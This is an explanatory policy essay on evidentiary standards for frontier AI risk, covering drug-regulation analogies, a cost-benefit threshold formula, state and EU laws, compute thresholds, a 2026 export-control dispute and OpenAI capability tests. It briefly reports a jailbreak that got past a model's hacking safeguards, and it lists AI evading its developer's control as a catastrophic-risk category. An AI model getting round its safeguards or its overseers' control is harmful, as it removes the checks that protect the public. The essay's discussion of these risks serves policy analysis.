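# What evidence should count as a known potential risk from frontier AI

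## What it means to know of a risk before any harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions at the level of a specialist and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments and developers fear some harms from them that nobody has yet seen, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help. Laws and company policies therefore require someone to act when certain evidence of danger appears, as well as when damage occurs. It is hard to decide which findings should be enough, because the usual proof that a thing is dangerous is that it has hurt people.

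A tripwire is a finding, specified in advance, that obliges a developer or government to act. In the example from Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a company or regulator names a capability that would spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction, and any model found to have it needs further safeguards. Much of the appeal is that models without the capability don't need these difficult and costly precautions. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six possible future capabilities as candidates for advance commitments. The practice has since spread. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such frameworks typically take this if-then form.

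Definitions of "frontier" AI have sometimes included the possibility of danger. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable ones that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, whether or not they do. They chose this definition because many of the precautions they wanted have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They did not think the models of 2023 were that dangerous yet. It is clearer, though, to use "frontier" to mean only "most capable" and to treat danger as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

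### Hazard, risk, harm and incident

In everyday speech, people use "risk" to mean a dangerous thing, the chance that it will hurt someone, and sometimes the injury itself. Anyone defining a tripwire needs a separate word for each of these meanings.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm includes illness, a disabled power grid, a violation of someone's rights and ruined property. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences.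 In the paper's example, the risk from an explosion at a chemical plant is greater if many people live nearby.

Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in the software that hospitals use. If strangers can use the model, that ability is a hazard. The risk is the chance that someone will use it to shut down hospitals within, say, the next year, combined with how bad that would be. If an engineer catches an attack just before any equipment stops, that is a near miss. If equipment stops and patients suffer, that is an incident, and their suffering is the harm.

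Most of what a developer can measure before releasing a model is hazard. A test score does not measure how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would succeed, or what defences they would meet, so two models with the same score can pose very different risks. The OECD wording does not resolve this, since it uses "plausibly" without giving a number. Perset and Aranda also class AI-related risks as hazards when those risks could lead to incidents, which blurs the distinction between the two. The useful concept for tripwires is potential risk, meaning a harm that has not yet happened but that there is reason to expect could happen.

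### How drug regulators handle unconfirmed dangers

Drug regulators work with something close to a "known potential risk" every day, and their vocabulary is more exact than that of AI policy. The *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2024), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which oversees the safety of medicines in the European Union, defines both identified and potential risks. An identified risk is an untoward occurrence for which there is "adequate evidence of an association" with the medicine, while a potential risk is one for which there is "some basis for suspicion" of an association that nobody has confirmed.

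One of the guideline's examples of a potential risk is a toxic effect seen in laboratory or animal studies but not in patients. Another is an excess of adverse events in a trial, large enough to raise suspicion but too small to suggest that the medicine was the cause. A potential risk can also be based on events known from other drugs of the same class, or on effects expected from the medicine's properties, even if the medicine itself has not harmed anyone. Similarly, a finding that one frontier model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work is some reason to suspect that the next model will too.

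The parallel is imperfect, because EMA does not sort risks by whether the harm has occurred. A risk may still be only "potential" after patients in a trial have fallen gravely ill, if doctors cannot tell whether the medicine was responsible. With frontier AI, the harm itself usually has not occurred. EMA's examples of identified risks all involve effects seen in people, so a catastrophe that researchers infer from laboratory tests would presumably remain a potential risk however good the tests were.

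The EMA still classes an important potential risk as a "safety concern", along with important identified risks and missing information, meaning gaps in knowledge that could matter clinically. A regulator can therefore know of a potential risk in an ordinary sense, because someone has stated a reason to suspect it and others can examine that reason.

American law pairs "known" and "potential" differently. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360bbb–3* (2021), the Secretary of Health and Human Services may authorise an unapproved drug, vaccine or device for use in an emergency. Among other conditions, the Secretary must conclude that it is "reasonable to believe" that the product may be effective, and that its "known and potential benefits" outweigh its "known and potential risks". The statute doesn't specify whether potential risks should count for less than known ones, or by how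 much. Where practicable, patients must also be told the extent to which the benefits and risks are unknown. A "significant potential" for an emergency can be enough to allow authorisation before one begins.

Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) describe this threshold as low and flexible. They count more than 400 authorisations related to COVID-19 between February 2020 and early March 2021, for products from ventilators to vaccines, on varying kinds of evidence. The comparison with a tripwire is imperfect because the low standard serves to let a product out, whereas a tripwire mostly serves to hold one back or surround it with safeguards. In both cases, though, waiting for stronger evidence can also harm people, which is why legislators accepted weaker evidence for emergencies.

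Evidence can also come from theory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. It counts historical comparison, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harms. The nuclear example is sound, but it makes AI look more predictable than it is. Physicists have a precise theory of what happens in a bomb, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained model will be able to do, and the report itself calls the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. A risk can therefore be known in principle before anyone observes harm, but whether the other available evidence is good enough has to be settled case by case.

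### What to show, how firmly, and who has to show it

Arguments over whether there is "enough evidence" tend to run three questions together.

It takes far less evidence to show that a model can give a novice correct advice on a step in making a weapon than to show that someone will kill people with the model's help. Frontier AI laws differ on which of these claims triggers a duty, so the evidence needed depends heavily on a law's exact wording.

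An evidentiary standard sets how strong the evidence for a claim must be before a duty or power applies. EMA's "some basis for suspicion" is near the bottom of the scale, and "reasonable to believe" is somewhat higher. "More likely than not", the usual test in civil courts, is higher again, and proof beyond reasonable doubt is near the top.

The party with the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and so loses when there is too little. For ordinary medicines in Europe, the company bears that burden. According to the European Medicines Agency, the authorities must refuse a medicine if its safety is not sufficiently demonstrated.

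The same test results can lead to different decisions depending on whether a danger must be proven or ruled out. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would help, either, so a rule that demanded proof of danger first would have required no extra safeguards.

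### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers usually have to decide how to respond to AI risks before the evidence is conclusive, a predicament that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting early may entrench rules that turn out to be useless or even harmful, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. There is now robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities. The dilemma is worse for risks from future capabilities, because the case for them rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

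Hypothetical risks can also become documented concerns. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), says that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and have gained unauthorised access to external databases. According to the report, the law is partly meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules, though this helps less with present decisions.

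The dilemma as stated describes two possible mistakes but gives no way to choose between them. EMA's guideline hints at one. It describes a "signal", the stage at which regulators first notice a possible link, as information of sufficient likelihood "to justify verificatory action". The evidence required depends on the action it would justify. A modest suspicion is enough to justify checking, which takes little effort, while withdrawing a medicine would require stronger evidence.

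### When a precaution is worth its cost

Simple arithmetic makes the same idea exact. Let *L* be the loss if a harm occurs, and *p* the probability, over some period, that a model brings it about. The expected loss is *pL*. A precaution costs *C* over the same period and removes a share *r* of the expected loss, so it saves *rpL* on average. It is worth taking when that saving exceeds its cost, *rpL* > *C*, or in other words when

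*p* > *C*/(*rL*).

Suppose a set of safeguards costs $50 million and would remove half of the expected loss from a harm that would cost $10 billion. Then *rL* is $5 billion, and the threshold for *p* is $50 million divided by $5 billion, or 1%. At exactly 1%, the expected loss is $100 million and the safeguards save $50 million, which is what they cost. At 3%, they save $150 million. If the safeguards removed only a tenth of the expected loss, *p* would have to exceed 5%. If they still removed half but cost $5 million, a probability above 0.1% would be enough.

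The *p* in this formula is the increase in probability due to the model. If a determined person could do the same damage with a search engine, that part of the danger is not included. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on this marginal risk, the risk beyond what earlier technologies pose.

A regulator who acts only when the claim "the harm will happen" is "more likely than not" to be true must wait until *p* passes 50%, fifty times the threshold in the example. Homeowners buy fire insurance at far lower probabilities. At a probability of 40%, the regulator would decline to require $50 million of safeguards that save $2 billion on average.

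The "more likely than not" standard is quite reasonable when applied to the claim "the risk is at least 1%". The 1% works as a risk threshold, a stated likelihood and severity of harm above which the risk is unacceptable. Someone has to show that the risk reaches that threshold, and "more likely than not" is how firmly they have to show it. A person can be fairly confident that a risk is at least 1% and almost as confident that the harm will not occur, and can reasonably act on both beliefs.

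Even this version can give the wrong answer when opinion about *p* is skewed. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 10%. The risk is then more likely than not to be below 1%, so the test is not met. But the expected loss depends on the average of the two possibilities, which is about 4%, so the safeguards are worth buying. The opposite error is also possible. If there is a 60% chance that *p* is 1.1% and a 40% chance that it is zero, the test is met even though the average is only 0.66%. A court-style standard is a workable approximation to this arithmetic, but it is least accurate when a small group of informed people think the danger is large.

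### Where the rule runs out

Nobody knows *p*, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Bommasani and colleagues report that experts reading the same partial evidence make very different predictions. Some place the less certain dangers decades away, while others think societal-scale harm could come within months. Applying the rule only requires judging whether *p* is above or below the threshold. In the example, if every credible estimate is above 1%, the differences between them do not affect the decision. If the estimates range from 0.01% to 10%, the formula cannot settle the decision, but it does show that the disagreement worth resolving is whether *p* is above 1%.

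Irreversible losses raise a different problem. The rule compares acting with not acting, but the real choice is often between acting now and acting next year with better information. If a regulator can lift a precaution later but nobody can undo the harm, that is a reason to act somewhat below the threshold. This applies to models whose trained parameters anyone can download, since, as Bengio and colleagues note, a developer cannot recall them after release. But rules can also be hard to reverse. An early choice of the wrong rule may shape policy for years, and then the value of waiting counts against the precaution. For the very worst outcomes, it is also doubtful that a dollar figure for *L* means much.

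Finally, the formula adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. A developer pays much of *C*, but other people bear most of *L*. Suppose the developer in the example would bear only $500 million of the $10 billion, through lawsuits and lost business. Its private threshold is then $50 million divided by $250 million, or 20%. Between 1% and 20%, the safeguards are worthwhile for society but a bad investment for the company, even if everyone agrees on the facts. A regulator who bears none of the cost may err towards too much caution, and *C* should include what users lose when a useful model is delayed. How far to lean towards precaution is disputed.

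Several kinds of evidence can inform estimates of these quantities. Capability tests measure what a model can do, often against a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards or other action are required. Controlled experiments can measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail, mostly informs *r*. Incident reports record what has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, in practice. Expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' probability estimates, is often the only source of a number for *p*. A developer may need the same evidence to argue that a danger is absent. It may face a rule-out standard, under which safeguards apply unless it can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Or it may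 have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

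## How frontier AI laws define the risk that triggers a duty

Frontier AI laws in the United States give a number for the size of the feared loss but not for its probability. They describe probability with words such as "foreseeable" and "material", so much will depend on how courts interpret those words. California's law came first, and New York and Illinois have since adopted its definition of the risk almost word for word.

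Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size through certain conduct by the model.

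### California's definition, phrase by phrase

The Act does not define "foreseeable". In American negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it, even if it has never happened before. Including such harms is essential in a law about potential risk. But the word excludes very little here. The legislature's findings already name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, so a developer could hardly argue that these were unforeseeable.

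The word "material" probably matters more, and the Act does not define it either. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A California court that adopted this approach would come close to multiplying *p* by *L*, and would surely treat a 1% chance of a thousand deaths as material. But no court is required to adopt it. A developer that put the chance at one in ten thousand could argue that the risk was immaterial, and the statute does not settle the question.

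A developer can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its main cause. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is the main cause of the deaths, but a model that supplied a missing step may still have contributed materially. The developer's relevant activities include storing a model and using it internally, so the definition covers danger from a model that someone could steal before its release.

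A single incident must also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, counting deaths and injuries together, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as damage, according to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). The single-incident requirement excludes harm spread across many smaller incidents, even when the total is large. If a model helped ten thousand unconnected fraudsters steal $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but each incident would fall far below the threshold.

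The harm must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

*California's SB 53*, an explainer from the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, presents the size of the harm and the kinds of conduct as alternative ways to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. The statute requires both, which makes the definition much narrower. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws in hospital software and then directs an attack that does $3 billion of damage. People supervised the attack throughout, the model did not help to build a weapon, and it stayed under its user's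 control. On a literal reading, the risk of such an attack is not a catastrophic risk in California, but it would be if the gang had started the model and left it to carry out the attack unsupervised.

The definition also leaves out risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. This puts the idea of marginal risk into law, since a developer is not responsible for a model that only repeats what is in a textbook. Other foundation models don't count as public sources, so a developer can't justify its release by pointing to another company's. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to help that no single document offers, such as picking out the relevant public facts for a novice and explaining why their experiment failed.

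### The developer writes its own tripwire

This definition does not specify when a developer has to act, and SB 53 leaves that decision to the developer. A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it applies safeguards in response. The Assembly committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

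The developer must then comply with its framework. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and in good faith. A developer therefore doesn't break this rule if it reasonably and honestly says that a dangerous model is safe. Two developers could also set very different capability thresholds and both comply. The main check on a lax threshold is that outsiders can read it and complain.

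An earlier version of the bill was closer to a capability standard. According to the committee, legislators merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The merger matters for evidence because capability tests measure hazard, and developers have much less data for judging risk.

The Act does set a standard of belief in its whistleblower protections. The committee describes these as covering certain safety staff who have "reasonable cause to believe" that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This standard is well short of proof, but meeting it only protects the employee who speaks up and does not oblige the company to address the danger.

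### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stricter kind of law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, puts the minimum for critical harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

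The first version of the New York bill contained a strong prohibition, but its causal test was demanding. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in causing it. "Probable" is a stricter standard than "foreseeable". If a model gives terrorists a one-in-fifty chance of succeeding with a weapon, their success is foreseeable, but few people would call it probable. On an ordinary reading, the test would have excluded many of the low-probability, high-severity dangers that prompted the bill.

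Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amended definition of risk opens with California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk", as quoted in the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' definitions, required frameworks and transparency reports as the same. New York thus dropped the word "probable", which had favoured developers, while moving towards a law based on disclosure.

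Illinois followed on 7 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its definition is "virtually identical" to the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 and the amended New York act both take effect on 1 January 2027. The important difference is that Illinois will require third-party audits of the evidence starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors may still have to use thresholds that the developer chose.

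### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and companies that build on a model.

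High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can therefore be legally labelled "with systemic risk" for being near the frontier, before anyone has shown how its abilities could lead to a particular harm. The provider must then look for ways this could happen by evaluating the model and assessing systemic risks. It must also reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

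Companies can use the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance. The Code names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes making attacks easier for people, so the Code covers the hospital attack that California's definition does not cover. The kinds of conduct in the American statutes include no equivalent to harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights, but like developers in California, they write their own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

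### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

These laws usually apply to a developer because of its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the three American states.

The two compute thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, using evidence such as benchmark results and numbers of users. California instead made compute part of the definition of a frontier model, so developers above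 the threshold cannot argue for an exception and the state cannot extend the law to a model below it.

Legislators wanted a measure that developers could know in advance. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

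6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That amount of compute is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The developer can calculate it before buying any computing time, whereas it can't run a dangerous-capability test until it has a model to test.

Compute is also easy to verify. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. No developer would spend that much by accident, and outsiders can inspect the bills. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour compute over almost any direct measure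 of danger.

The Assembly committee reasoned that AI progress has come mostly from scaling, so the most advanced models are generally those that need the most computation. This reasoning has limits, because the committee also lists R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a frontier model. DeepSeek reports that R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. The later training that produced R1 added comparatively little.

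The committee also recounts a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it sought toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The system was small and far below either threshold, and because it was a narrow tool, it would not have met California's definition of a foundation model however large it was.

Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on a large model's answers, to transfer ability without repeating the compute used to train the large one. Neither threshold counts the computation a model spends on each question after training, though more of it may improve the model's performance. California's legislature acknowledged part of the problem when it wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

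A fixed compute threshold also produces more false alarms over time. The committee cites a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. If that is roughly right, a threshold that covers only frontier models one year will cover ordinary products a few years later. An inefficient developer could also cross it with a mediocre model. These false alarms are tolerable as long as crossing the threshold only obliges a company to write reports and run tests, but compute would be very poor evidence for banning a model.

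### The export controls of June 2026

The US government relied on none of these definitions when it forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

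Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions he cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used this power before. The other, a regulation of the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, applies where there is an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will use or obtain an item. The regulation does not define "unacceptable" by the probability or size of the harm. Lawyers dispute whether using a model over the internet is an export at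 all.

Lutnick offered very little evidence in public. He wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of diversion (Karen Freifeld, Reuters, 2026), but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The reasons came out indirectly. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, meaning to get round its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave more detail. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's.

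Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. On the day of the order, it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

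Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable would have barely reduced the expected loss, and *r* in the earlier formula would be close to zero. The government's case looks stronger if the bypass was a sign that a broader one might follow. By Anthropic's own account, the model behind Fable's safeguards could exploit software better than all but the most skilled human experts. That is some basis for suspicion, and perhaps for a short pause, but officials published nothing that would let an outsider estimate how likely a broader bypass was.

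Under California's wording, the feared misuse might not have counted as a catastrophic risk, because a person who steers a model towards software flaws is supervising it. If it had counted, Anthropic's main defence would have been weaker, since information does not qualify for the public-source exclusion just because other foundation models can produce it.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the department's "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds", the red-team reports behind the decision, and the conditions for reversing it.

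By then the department was already negotiating with Anthropic. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos again after determining that appropriate safeguards were in place, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and access returned on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

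Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control agency, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, had done the technical assessment and that other agencies had not needed to review the order. His reported answers did not include the assessment's findings.

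Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the same section provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The administration reportedly finished the resulting "voluntary framework" in August but declined to publish it.

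Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. His best evidence is that OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline. Kessler's testimony supports Conner's argument. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the framework. Conner allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. By October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare, the framework was still secret, and it was unclear even which models it covered. Without the text, the public cannot check what finding would lead the government to stop a release.

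### The standards side by side

| Law | Wording | Who must show what | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Large developers assess their models against thresholds they set themselves | The developer's assessments, with any outside evaluators' role disclosed |
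| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | "Unreasonable risk of critical harm"; harm a "probable consequence" | To penalise a release, the state would have had to show unreasonable risk | Evidence tying the developer's activities to the harm |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Virtually identical to California | Much as in California, with an outside check | Developer's assessments, plus third-party audits from 2028 |
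| EU AI Act | "Reasonably foreseeable" negative effects that can spread at scale | Above 10^25 operations, the provider must rebut a presumption or manage the risks | Compute, benchmarks, number of users, model evaluations |
| US export controls, June 2026 | "Unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use or diversion | The Commerce Department decides; the company must then seek a licence | No published criteria; in this case a reported jailbreak and an unpublished assessment |

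## Capability tests and thresholds

The American laws leave each large developer to define its own triggers for action, and most of the triggers companies have written are capability thresholds. To set one, a company describes a threat, decides which ability an attacker lacks, chooses a test to represent that ability, picks a cut-off score and commits to a response. Each step adds an assumption that the company cannot check from the final score.

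### From a threat to a cut-off score

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. (California's law starts at just over 50 people.) One threat behind OpenAI's biological threshold is that a novice, someone with only a basic relevant technical background, makes a known biological weapon. This assumes that some novices would try, and that they are the right people to worry about at this threshold.

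The next step is to name the ability. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps novices make such a weapon, beyond the help they could get from tools available in 2021. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mostly lack laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn through lab work and rarely write down. If the main obstacle is instead obtaining the pathogen or working in secret for months, a model that excels at troubleshooting adds much less danger than one would infer from its score.

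OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how Astra, released in September 2026, performed on four tests of this skill. The first has 322 virology questions, some with images, and the model gets credit for a question only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. The second has 108 questions about errors that the test's makers planted in published laboratory procedures. The third has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge. For the fourth, scientists wrote up 52 procedures from their own laboratories and wrote three questions about each. All four tests describe the problem clearly in writing. A novice might not notice that an experiment had gone wrong, or might describe the problem badly, and only trials with human participants can measure how much that matters.

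OpenAI sets the cut-off on three of the tests at roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the tacit-knowledge test, it uses the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is taken as the group's answer. The groups of experts were small, with 36 virologists for one test, 19 scientists for another and 12 for a third. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on two or three individuals. The 80th percentile is also a convention, since nobody has shown that a novice becomes dangerous when their adviser outscores four-fifths of specialists.

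OpenAI requires a model rated High to have strong protection against theft, and safeguards against misuse before its release. But crossing a cut-off does not trigger these requirements automatically, because OpenAI treats the cut-offs as "indicative". A group of company leaders weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which senior leadership can reject.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
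|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

After adjusting for refusals, Astra passed three of the four cut-offs. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, but said that laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion. The one failure is odd because Astra fell short of the experts on published procedures, which it could have read about in training, but beat them on unpublished ones. The two tests may measure different skills, or the expert groups may have been too small to give reliable cut-offs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests, so deciding what to do when their results conflict is a matter of judgement.

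A low score on a test of whether a model can help with laboratory work is more informative than a high one. If novices cannot succeed without that help and the model cannot give it, the model adds little danger by that route, provided the testers drew out its full ability. A high score removes that reassurance, which is enough to justify a precaution. It is still weak evidence that anyone could make a weapon, because a novice may lack much else that is needed.

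### Scores that misstate ability

How reassuring a low score is depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. If testers give the model poor prompts, too few tools or too little time, an attacker may be able to get it to do things it failed to do in the test.

The tacit-knowledge test shows how large the error can be. Astra's raw score was 63.3%, or 38 correct answers out of 60, and a developer that published only that score would have reported that the model was safely below the cut-off of 48. But Astra declined to answer 16 of the questions fully, because OpenAI trains its models to avoid dangerous biology. OpenAI counts such responses as successes to get a cautious upper bound, which raises the total to 54. If Astra had guessed at those 16 questions, with four options each, it would have got about four right and stayed below the cut-off. If it had done as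 well on them as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86% and passed. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, since training a model to refuse does not remove its knowledge of biology.

A cleaner solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests. OpenAI tested one for its more severe "Critical" biological threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also tested a helpful-only version of Astra on some tasks.

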